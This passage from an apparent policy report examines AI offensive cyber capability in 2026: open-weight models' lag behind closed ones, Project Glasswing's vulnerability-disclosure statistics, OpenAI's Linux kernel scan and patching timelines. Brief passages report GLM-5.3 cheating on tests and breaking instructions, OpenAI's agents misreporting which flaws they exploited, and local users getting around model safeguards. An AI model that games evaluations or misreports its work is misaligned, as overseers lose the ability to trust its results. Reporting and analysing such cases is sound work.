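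AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network with no active defenders, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly by not tuning its methods to them.

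Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, reached a similar figure using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks roughly half as long as closed ones could.

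### Have open-weight models matched the 2026 jump?

AISI's figures compare open-weight models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from the lag it measured whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

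Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it well below the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it beat GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels of an exploit development test.

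GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano and colleagues, writing in late September, say it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry finds that GLM-5.3's score on a cyber version of Epoch's index matches that of the best closed models six to seven months before. This estimate is newer than AISI's but uses different tests, so comparing the two can't show whether the lead is growing.

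A model that gets answers by cheating may also be less capable than its score suggests, although a real attacker wouldn't care whether it followed the rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

Two smaller comparisons differ on how far weaker models lag behind. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated test server. Two closed models succeeded, in about three and a half hours and six hours. GLM-5.3 still had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models never completed the first step. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, describes tests by the firm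 Vals on simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which is available only to trusted partners.

The results are compatible if the tasks differ in difficulty. Once the leading model can do most of a test, the performance ceiling leaves its score little room to rise, and weaker models close the gap. A hard job that only the newest models can do shows the full lead. Defenders therefore probably have less time to fix ordinary weaknesses than flaws that take great skill to exploit. Hacktron's result comes from a single job, though, so it is little evidence of how common such hard jobs are.

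### What the software figures leave out

The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows open-weight models trailing by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months on the general index. AISI says its cyber results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work. It separately reports that open-weight models generally trail the most advanced models by four to eight months. Together, these findings would suggest that anyone could soon download a model with the same laboratory skill, but the lag in biology could be shorter or longer than the general one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do. That result reflects what the model will answer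 rather than how much it knows, and users who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

### Using the time as an adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that plans to keep dangerous models out of attackers' hands indefinitely confuse restricting the frontier with restricting a fixed level of capability. Governments can watch the few companies that reach the frontier because reaching it keeps getting more expensive. But any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and one that required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon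 needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough soil.

Toner's alternative resembles what Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Much of it needs no AI. Her examples include training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field. She also accepts that frontier models can help defend against weaker ones, but only to some extent and in some cases.

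Several of these projects would take years, but the measured lead is a matter of months. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the open release of new capabilities for a limited time. The other is to forecast them so that defenders can start preparing earlier. With a year's warning and a six-month lead, defenders would have 18 months. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Abrupt jumps like those of April 2026 are harder to prepare for through forecasting.

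She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or the necessary changes might be too hard to make. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

More spending can have a similar effect without any new technique. Lyptus found that the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could process five times as much text per task. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, that gain equals about ten months of progress, longer than most estimates of the lead. If open-weight models respond in the same way, an attacker with last year's model and a large budget could match a frontier model running on a small budget. The larger budget need not be very large. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85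 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far for that money. Defenders can spend more too, but a lead measured at equal budgets overstates the time they have against an attacker willing to outspend them.

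## Can AI find and fix software flaws before attackers find them?

AI models can now find thousands of flaws in widely used programs, and for much of 2026 selected defenders had the best of these models before the public did. Far fewer flaws have been fixed, because someone has to confirm that each one is real, get the program's developers to deal with it, and release a patch.

### From suspected flaw to released patch

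A defensive search starts with a scan, in which a model reads a program's code and lists suspected flaws. A person or another AI agent then tries to confirm each one by triggering it in an isolated copy of the program. Confirmed flaws are rated for severity, based on what an attacker could gain and how hard the attack would be. The finder reports each flaw privately to the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. Someone writes a patch, and the maintainers test and release it. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install it.

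DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see how much of the work of finding and fixing flaws software could do without people. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real programs into which the organizers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of these and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. The contest was easier than real life in one respect, because no overworked maintainer had to read the reports and decide whether to accept the patches.

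In late 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's DeepMind laboratory and Project Zero security team, found a flaw in SQLite, a database program used in most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it the same day, before the affected version was released. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, this one known only to attackers. Google's analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to use it, and those signs guided the search. The following month, Google listed 20 more flaws that the agent had found in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. A human expert checked each flaw before Google reported it, which would be much harder to do for thousands of flaws.

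### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. In June it invited about 150 more, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Fasano and colleagues report that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was close to that level in less than four months.

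Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and outsiders can follow this part of the project. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of May 22, reports that the scan had covered more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 candidate flaws. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of these as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projected from these results that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The projection holds only if the unchecked candidates would be confirmed at the same rate.

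Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers by that date, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

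By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported in May. The November 2 version of Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for flaws of every severity. The percentages are recomputed from the counts.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the scans | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
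| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

In May the same dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those 1,596 flaws after more than five months. The true share could be higher if many of the May reports were duplicates, which Anthropic has since stopped counting, or if maintainers made fixes that Anthropic missed. Even so, the 90-day window no longer explains most of the gap.

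Some of the delay comes before maintainers receive a report. Of the 6,009 findings the firms confirmed, Anthropic lists only 1,862 as reported after review. Some of the other 4,147 repeat known flaws, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once. Maintainers therefore have to weed out any false alarms in almost two-thirds of the reports they received.

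### Is the fix rate 0.6% or 12%?

The most detailed criticism of the project is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Garrity relies on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of 37,966 findings, 7,349 were in the ledger on November 2 and only 217 were labeled "fixed". Since early September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity calls the result a "staggering failure".

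He also counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalog, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. That is about 0.5% of the 93,450 entries published so far in 2026, and he knows of only two that attackers have used.

Two days later, the German technology site KIberblick compared these claims with the dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026). It accepted Garrity's individual numbers but disputed his reading of them. Most of the 37,966 findings are unreviewed candidates, so dividing fixes by that total mixes confirmed flaws with guesses. The count of 217 also leaves out most known patches, since the dashboard lists 629. The ledger may lag because Anthropic releases the details of each finding in stages. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, a similar gap. By the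 dashboard's count, maintainers added 208 fixes during the period in which VulnCheck counted 15.

Press reports have made the confusion worse. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) says the 217 fixes are less than 0.5% of all findings, but the correct figure is 0.57%. He also says the 4,866 reported flaws are almost 13% of the 5,276 ledger entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawals. They are 92% of those entries and 13% of all 37,966 candidates.

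The fix rate is 0.57% (ledger fixes over all candidates), 1.7% (dashboard patches over all candidates), 4.1% (ledger fixes over the 5,276 remaining entries) or 12.4% (dashboard patches over reported flaws), depending on which counts are used. The last is closest in meaning to the fix rate in the ten-flaw example, which covered flaws the defender knows about. It is still approximate, because it leaves out flaws that Anthropic has confirmed but not reported and includes unreviewed reports that may be wrong. It also counts as unfixed any trivial flaws that maintainers have reasonably postponed and any flaws reported too recently to fix. Correcting for any of these would not plausibly bring 12.4% near the 91% threshold in the ten-flaw example.

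Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November, and he took this to mean that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws already known to others may instead be among the 419 withdrawn entries, along with findings that Anthropic retracted for other reasons.

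He has better reason to distrust the 94.2% figure. It covers only the candidates that firms have reviewed, a sixth of the total. It also includes real bugs that the maintainers won't fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach that part of the code. The firms may also rate severity higher than the maintainers do, as Claude does. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

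The low count of attacks, two among 442 catalog entries, could mean that the project worked or that attackers had little use for these flaws. If maintainers patch a flaw and users install the patch before any attacker finds it, the flaw will never appear in a count of attacks, so the other flaws weren't necessarily harmless.

KIberblick also objects that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners fix in their own software. Anthropic said those partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, but it did not say how many they had fixed. The ledger's omission of private fixes is a good reason not to judge the whole project by it, but outsiders cannot count those fixes as a success without knowing how many there were.

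### Volunteers and companies

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices. In May he received five Mythos findings described as confirmed. Hours of work showed that three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real flaw of low severity. By November Anthropic had sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published, he had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and left nine undecided. He had therefore rejected 76% of the published reports he had ruled on.

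Other reviewers have had better results. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who sign up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional penetration testers checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software secures much of the web, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm the flaw at once.

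The testers and Stenberg were probably answering different questions. An outside tester can show that a program misbehaves, but its maintainer knows which inputs the program should treat as untrusted, and therefore whether the misbehavior would help an attacker. curl is also a single project, and its results may be unusual. Still, the maintainer decides whether a patch gets written, and every rejected report takes time that could have been spent on a patch.

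Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). Gascón helps run the office that catalogs vulnerabilities for the OpenJS Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many of these programs. The office had published three CVE entries in all of 2025 and 146 by late October 2026. It closed from September 17 to October 6 so that its people could rest, following an earlier break at curl. September was still its busiest month on record, with 34 entries in 16 days. No emergency arose during the break, but an office that has to close for three weeks has little capacity to handle many more reports.

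Since October 26, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because of what Stenberg calls an "avalanche". This saves the maintainers from handling each report in secret, but it lets attackers see the flaw before a patch exists. In the same month, Google suspended part of its reward program for open-source flaws after receiving many invalid automated reports, according to Clubic's *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux et développe des stratégies d'exploitation*.

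A company that searches its own code avoids much of this, because its staff know what the program is for and it can assign paid engineers to fix what they find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged that false alarms were less frequent than with human testers. Neither result shows what share of the discovered flaws were fixed, since Mozilla counted only flaws it fixed and Cloudflare only bugs it found.

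Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to companies, provides a better comparison. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. That is over three times as many patches as Anthropic's open-source reports had produced by November. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

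But volunteers can sometimes keep up. KIberblick runs a small scanning service and says it has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. It credits the careful checking and demonstration it provides with each report. The number of reports per project can't fully explain the fix rate, because KIberblick averaged eight and Anthropic seven and a half. KIberblick has an interest in praising its own method, though, and 15 chosen projects may be easier to work with than 680.

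OpenAI has built similar checking into its Patch the Planet program. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documents on what counts as a threat, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and submit a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that without these checks, frontier models' false alarms can add to maintainers' backlogs. The program moves the work to paid staff, so its output still depends on how many skilled people someone will pay.

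So far most of the money has gone toward finding flaws. At Glasswing's launch Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that it added $35 million in credits for open-source security in August. Credits can help maintainers write patches, but volunteers can't use them for living expenses. The Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, describes $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies specifically to help maintainers sort the reports and fix the flaws. In June Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws toward fixing them.

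### OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the operating system core used by Android phones, supercomputers and most cloud servers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the counts from OpenAI's report. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered most. Another listed 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours, and further agents reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in 30 hours. The agents then built 1,169 working exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. By OpenAI's count, these exploits relied on 948 distinct flaws.

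The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Hackaday notes that the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a single flaw of this kind. The difference suggests why finding flaws is no longer the main constraint, although a prize doesn't measure what the winner spent on the search.

The usage bill doesn't include the work of OpenAI's researchers, who review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. The agents' claims need this checking. In an early run the agents reported 200 successes, and reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's system also writes a patch for each flaw. According to Clubic, some early patches risked slowing the kernel down or missed variants of the same flaw, and OpenAI adjusted the system before sending several hundred reports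 and patches to the maintainers.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees the kernel, was cautiously hopeful on November 8. He wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, and that this "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes the remark. The kernel is a more favorable case than a program maintained by two volunteers, because it has many contributors whose employers pay them to work on it.

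### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Fixing a flaw before attackers find it protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Suppose a defender finds and patches 100 flaws in a program, and an attacker, searching separately, finds 50. If 25 flaws are on both lists, the patches make half of the attacker's flaws useless. If only two are on both, the attacker can still use 48, and 98 of the 100 patches make no difference to this attacker.

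The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. If the two searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the same reasoning gives:

total flaws ≈ (defender's finds × attacker's finds) / finds in common

If 25 flaws are in common, the program has about 200, and the defender has found half of them. If two are in common, it has about 2,500, and the defender has found 4%. A low overlap therefore suggests that the search is far from the point at which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model starts to favor defense.

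Before the current AI models, researchers found that only a modest share of software flaws were independently rediscovered within a year. In the RAND data that seemed to support Rescorla's pessimism, outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a private stock of zero days in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 publicly reported vulnerabilities and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. Some flaws lasted much longer than that. The oldest that Anthropic described at Glasswing's launch had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

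The protection defenders get from finding flaws first depends on what share of the flaws an attacker finds have already been fixed. These rediscovery rates can understate that protection because they measure the share of the defender's findings that other people also find. Suppose a defender with a frontier model finds 1,000 flaws, and an attacker with a weaker model finds 100, 90 of which the defender also found. Only 9% of the defender's findings have been rediscovered, but patching them all would remove 90% of the flaws the attacker found. This is the strongest argument for giving defenders a capability lead, but it depends on weaker models finding mostly the easier flaws, which better models also find.

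AI searches may also have increased the overlap, though nobody has measured it well. In his September analysis, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Testers checked 97 OSS Scanner findings, and 11 repeated known issues or other findings, so at most 11% were rediscoveries of other people's work. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a serious kernel flaw called Dirty Frag on April 30, 2026. According to The Record, he said an unrelated third party independently published an exploit for it on May 7. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that little of a 90-day window may remain usable.

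The kernel scan may contain the largest overlap on record. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis, 61 privilege-escalation flaws had patches in the main kernel, 43 had patches waiting for inclusion, and people were publicly discussing 299 more. Help Net Security and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* both treat these as part of OpenAI's 948. On that reading, others knew of up to 403 of the flaws, or 43%, within days. Hackaday's account has other contributors patching different flaws during the scan, in which case the numbers are not evidence of overlap. Some of the discussion could also have followed OpenAI's own reports. The 43% is best treated as an upper limit, and it comes from a program that an unusual number of people were searching at the time.

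Firefox's experience is a reason not to infer too much from a high overlap between two models' findings. After Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's new model found 81 more of high severity, which Mozilla has since patched. Either the earlier search missed them or later updates introduced them. Two similar models may find mostly the same flaws and miss the same difficult ones, so the formula would underestimate how many are left. A newer model then finds some of those, giving whoever has it first a new set of flaws to fix or exploit.

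Anthropic's backlog illustrates roughly how much delay could matter at different rates of rediscovery. Outside firms had confirmed 4,147 findings that Anthropic had not listed as reported after review. Assuming for simplicity that all of them were distinct and still unpatched, outsiders would find about 60 in 90 days at RAND's old rate, or about 220 at a rate of 20% a year. If the upper limit from the kernel applied, outsiders would already know about more than 1,700. Most of those outsiders might be other defenders, but an attacker who finds one of the flaws has no reason to report it and can use it while it remains in Anthropic's queue.

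## Do software fixes arrive before the attacks?

Defenders who find a flaw first still have to patch most of the affected machines before anyone has a working exploit, and releasing the patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

### Why installation takes months

The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already using, and 107 days to patch others. The data date from February 2026, before the year's largest patch releases, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that customers of the testing company Synack were quicker, taking 38 days on average in 2025, down from 63 the year before. But these customers pay for regular security tests, so they are probably more careful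 than most.

Part of the delay is sensible caution, because a patch can break the software it repairs. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to fix what its September 2026 updates broke. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Companies therefore often test each update before installing it across a network. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes how the new volume of patches strains the people who do this work.

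Organizations also lose track of what software they run. Murphy and Stone describe how this happened at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. On March 6, 2017, the developers of a program that Equifax used announced a serious flaw. Equifax alerted its staff and finished patching within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on May 13, and Equifax did not notice until July 30. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans.

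Some equipment can be updated only by its manufacturer, and some can't be updated at all. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in 2014, was easy to fix on an ordinary web server. But industrial control systems and network equipment contained the same code, and their owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to build and test an update. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, there was no update.

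### What a patch gives away

AI makes it much faster to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. While Murphy and Stone were building a test of AI hacking skill, one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only the flaws' public descriptions, the programs' code history and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. A patch can also point to similar flaws nearby. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and days later Chinese state hackers were attacking a similar flaw that the patch had not fixed.

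A hint about an unpatched flaw may now be enough to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, when he knew only roughly what it was about. Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready works only if attackers can do little with rumors. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, have decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Hackaday reports that they did so because other researchers keep finding flaws that AI tools have already found. Users get each fix sooner but have more updates to install.

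Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit newly published flaws vary widely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on that list fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. If organizations patched at a steady rate that left half of the flaws open after 87 days, they would have patched only about 4% by day five. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much slower estimate from VulnCheck, a median of 80 days to known exploitation, down from 120. That is close to the 87 days organizations would need to patch half of the flaws. Both estimates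 exclude the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use.

### 95,000 flaws and 217 known to be exploited

Microsoft's November 2026 release fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities, 63 of them critical. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the company's total for the year at more than 5,100, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft says AI helped it find so many. Attackers were known to be using only one of the 1,093 when the patches came out. Across all companies' products, the CVE catalog had gained about 95,000 entries in 2026, and CISA had added 217 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, or about one for every 440 new CVE entries.

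These counts miss some attacks because CISA can list only exploitation that someone has noticed, and attackers may start using a flaw after its patch appears. Rapid7 (2026) notes that within days CISA added several of the flaws Microsoft patched in May to its list. But the gap is too large for any plausible number of missed attacks to explain.

One explanation is that most flaws don't matter. They may be hard to reach, sit in software that few people use, or give an attacker nothing of value. If so, a company can patch the few hundred dangerous ones quickly and take its time over the rest, which is roughly what several security companies recommend. The other explanation is that attackers have had more flaws than they could find time to use, and someone with one reliable way into a network doesn't need a second. On this view, many of the unused flaws are dangerous, and AI will let attackers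 use more of them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides data for a rough test, covering January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the Google report's main figures. The monthly averages below are calculated from those figures and the 48,244 catalog entries published in 2025.

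| Monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws in the catalog | 4,020 | about 7,600 | +89% |
| Flaws seen exploited | 10.6 | 17.6 | +67% |
| Exploited as zero days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| Exploited after disclosure (remainder) | 2.6 | 6.6 | more than doubled |

Exploitation would have risen by 89%, in line with discovery, if a fixed share of flaws were worth attacking, and not at all if attackers had a fixed amount of labor. The actual increase falls between the two, so the totals don't show whether flaws or labor limited attackers more. The kind of flaw they exploited is more informative. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, where attackers mainly have to turn a patch or an announcement into a working exploit. AI has made that work easier, and Google Threat Intelligence Group considers it possible that attackers are using AI for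 it. However, the last row of the table depends on rounded averages and small numbers, and attackers may just have had more public flaws to choose from.

Many of the flaws that AI finds are serious. Half of those that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing their AI tools at sensitive software. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 1%, close to the rate it found for flaws in general.

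Labor therefore seems to be at least part of the limit, but the wave of attacks we would then expect has not arrived. CyberScoop reports that in September Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, said he had seen no matching spike in active exploits "yet". CISA's list is still the best guide to what to patch first. But a flaw is listed only after someone has been attacked, so a company that waits for the listing before patching risks being among the first victims.

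### Organizations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone call the poorly protected companies that attackers have mostly ignored "trailing-edge" organizations, as opposed to "leading-edge" ones such as Google, which invest heavily in security and can change quickly. An attack on either kind makes financial sense only if:

chance of success × value of the target to the attacker > cost of the attack

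Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attempted break-in costs $5,000 in skilled labor and succeeds one time in ten. Attacks are then profitable only against companies worth more than $50,000 to the attacker. If AI reduces the cost to $100, any company worth more than $1,000 to the attacker becomes a target, even if its security has not changed.

AI can change who is able to attack and how likely they are to be caught, as well as the price of an attack. Skilled attackers are scarce partly because the software industry pays well for the same abilities, but an AI agent can do much of the work and coach people who lack the skill. Police and intelligence agencies often identify attackers from reused code or the hours they work, and AI may remove some of these clues, which would lower the risk of arrest.

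Trailing-edge companies could respond by spending more, but they usually do so only after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will all try to hire from the same small pool of security specialists. Modernizing old systems is also slow. Equifax began a security overhaul two years before its breach but still had not met several of its main goals when the breach happened. A company also doesn't bear all the harm its weak security causes. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021, drivers across the South rushed to buy gasoline.

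Moody's also expects small and mid-sized companies to become more attractive targets as attacks get cheaper, but it considers organizations with large networks particularly exposed because they have more places to attack. In both accounts, an organization's size matters less than how quickly it patches.

### What AI gives each side

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collects nine standard arguments that cyber conflict favors defense and nine that it favors offense, and asks how AI would affect each. He concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

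One advantage defenders have is that they control the machines. A company can run the largest AI model it can afford on its own systems and let it read everything on the network. An intruder has to use a model small enough to run unnoticed on the victim's computers, or send data to a bigger model elsewhere and risk detection. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software. A defender can easily scan it for flaws, but an intruder cannot scan it on the spot and would risk detection by sending it out. This could preserve some of the defender's lead even after attackers can download equally good models.

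The advantage applies only inside the defender's network. Attackers can search open-source software for flaws on their own machines, with any model they like. A better model also doesn't guarantee that the defender wins, because hiding in a running program is a very different task from finding an intruder there.

Lohn lists two attacker advantages that help explain slow patching. Defenders need their systems to keep working, while an attacker whose tool crashes can often try again. Defenders also need more people's permission, whether to buy a tool or to shut down a suspicious program. Faster AI helps attackers more when defenders are held up by approvals. But Lohn sees more room for improvement in defense, because attackers already move fast and patching is much slower than it needs to be. AI that made companies more confident that an update was safe would have an outsized effect.

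Lohn is more hopeful about small organizations than Murphy and Stone are. He argues that if AI with an expert's skill were widely available, any organization could set up its defenses as well as a large company does. Small ones might even become the harder targets, because they have less to defend. Murphy and Stone accept that AI could help, for example by keeping an inventory that would have included Equifax's forgotten application. But they doubt that trailing-edge companies will adopt it in time, since every network is different and someone has to pay to fit the tools to each one. The disagreement is mostly about whether these companies will buy and use the tools. Some companies have ignored free patches for months, which is a reason to side with Murphy and Stone. Lohn's argument is strongest where a supplier can build the protection into a product its customers already use.

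AI also adds to what defenders have to protect. Lohn expects it to produce more software, and AI systems can themselves be manipulated. Google counted more than 1,500 new vulnerabilities in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, though attackers are confirmed to have used only a handful.

### AI in real attacks and in simulations

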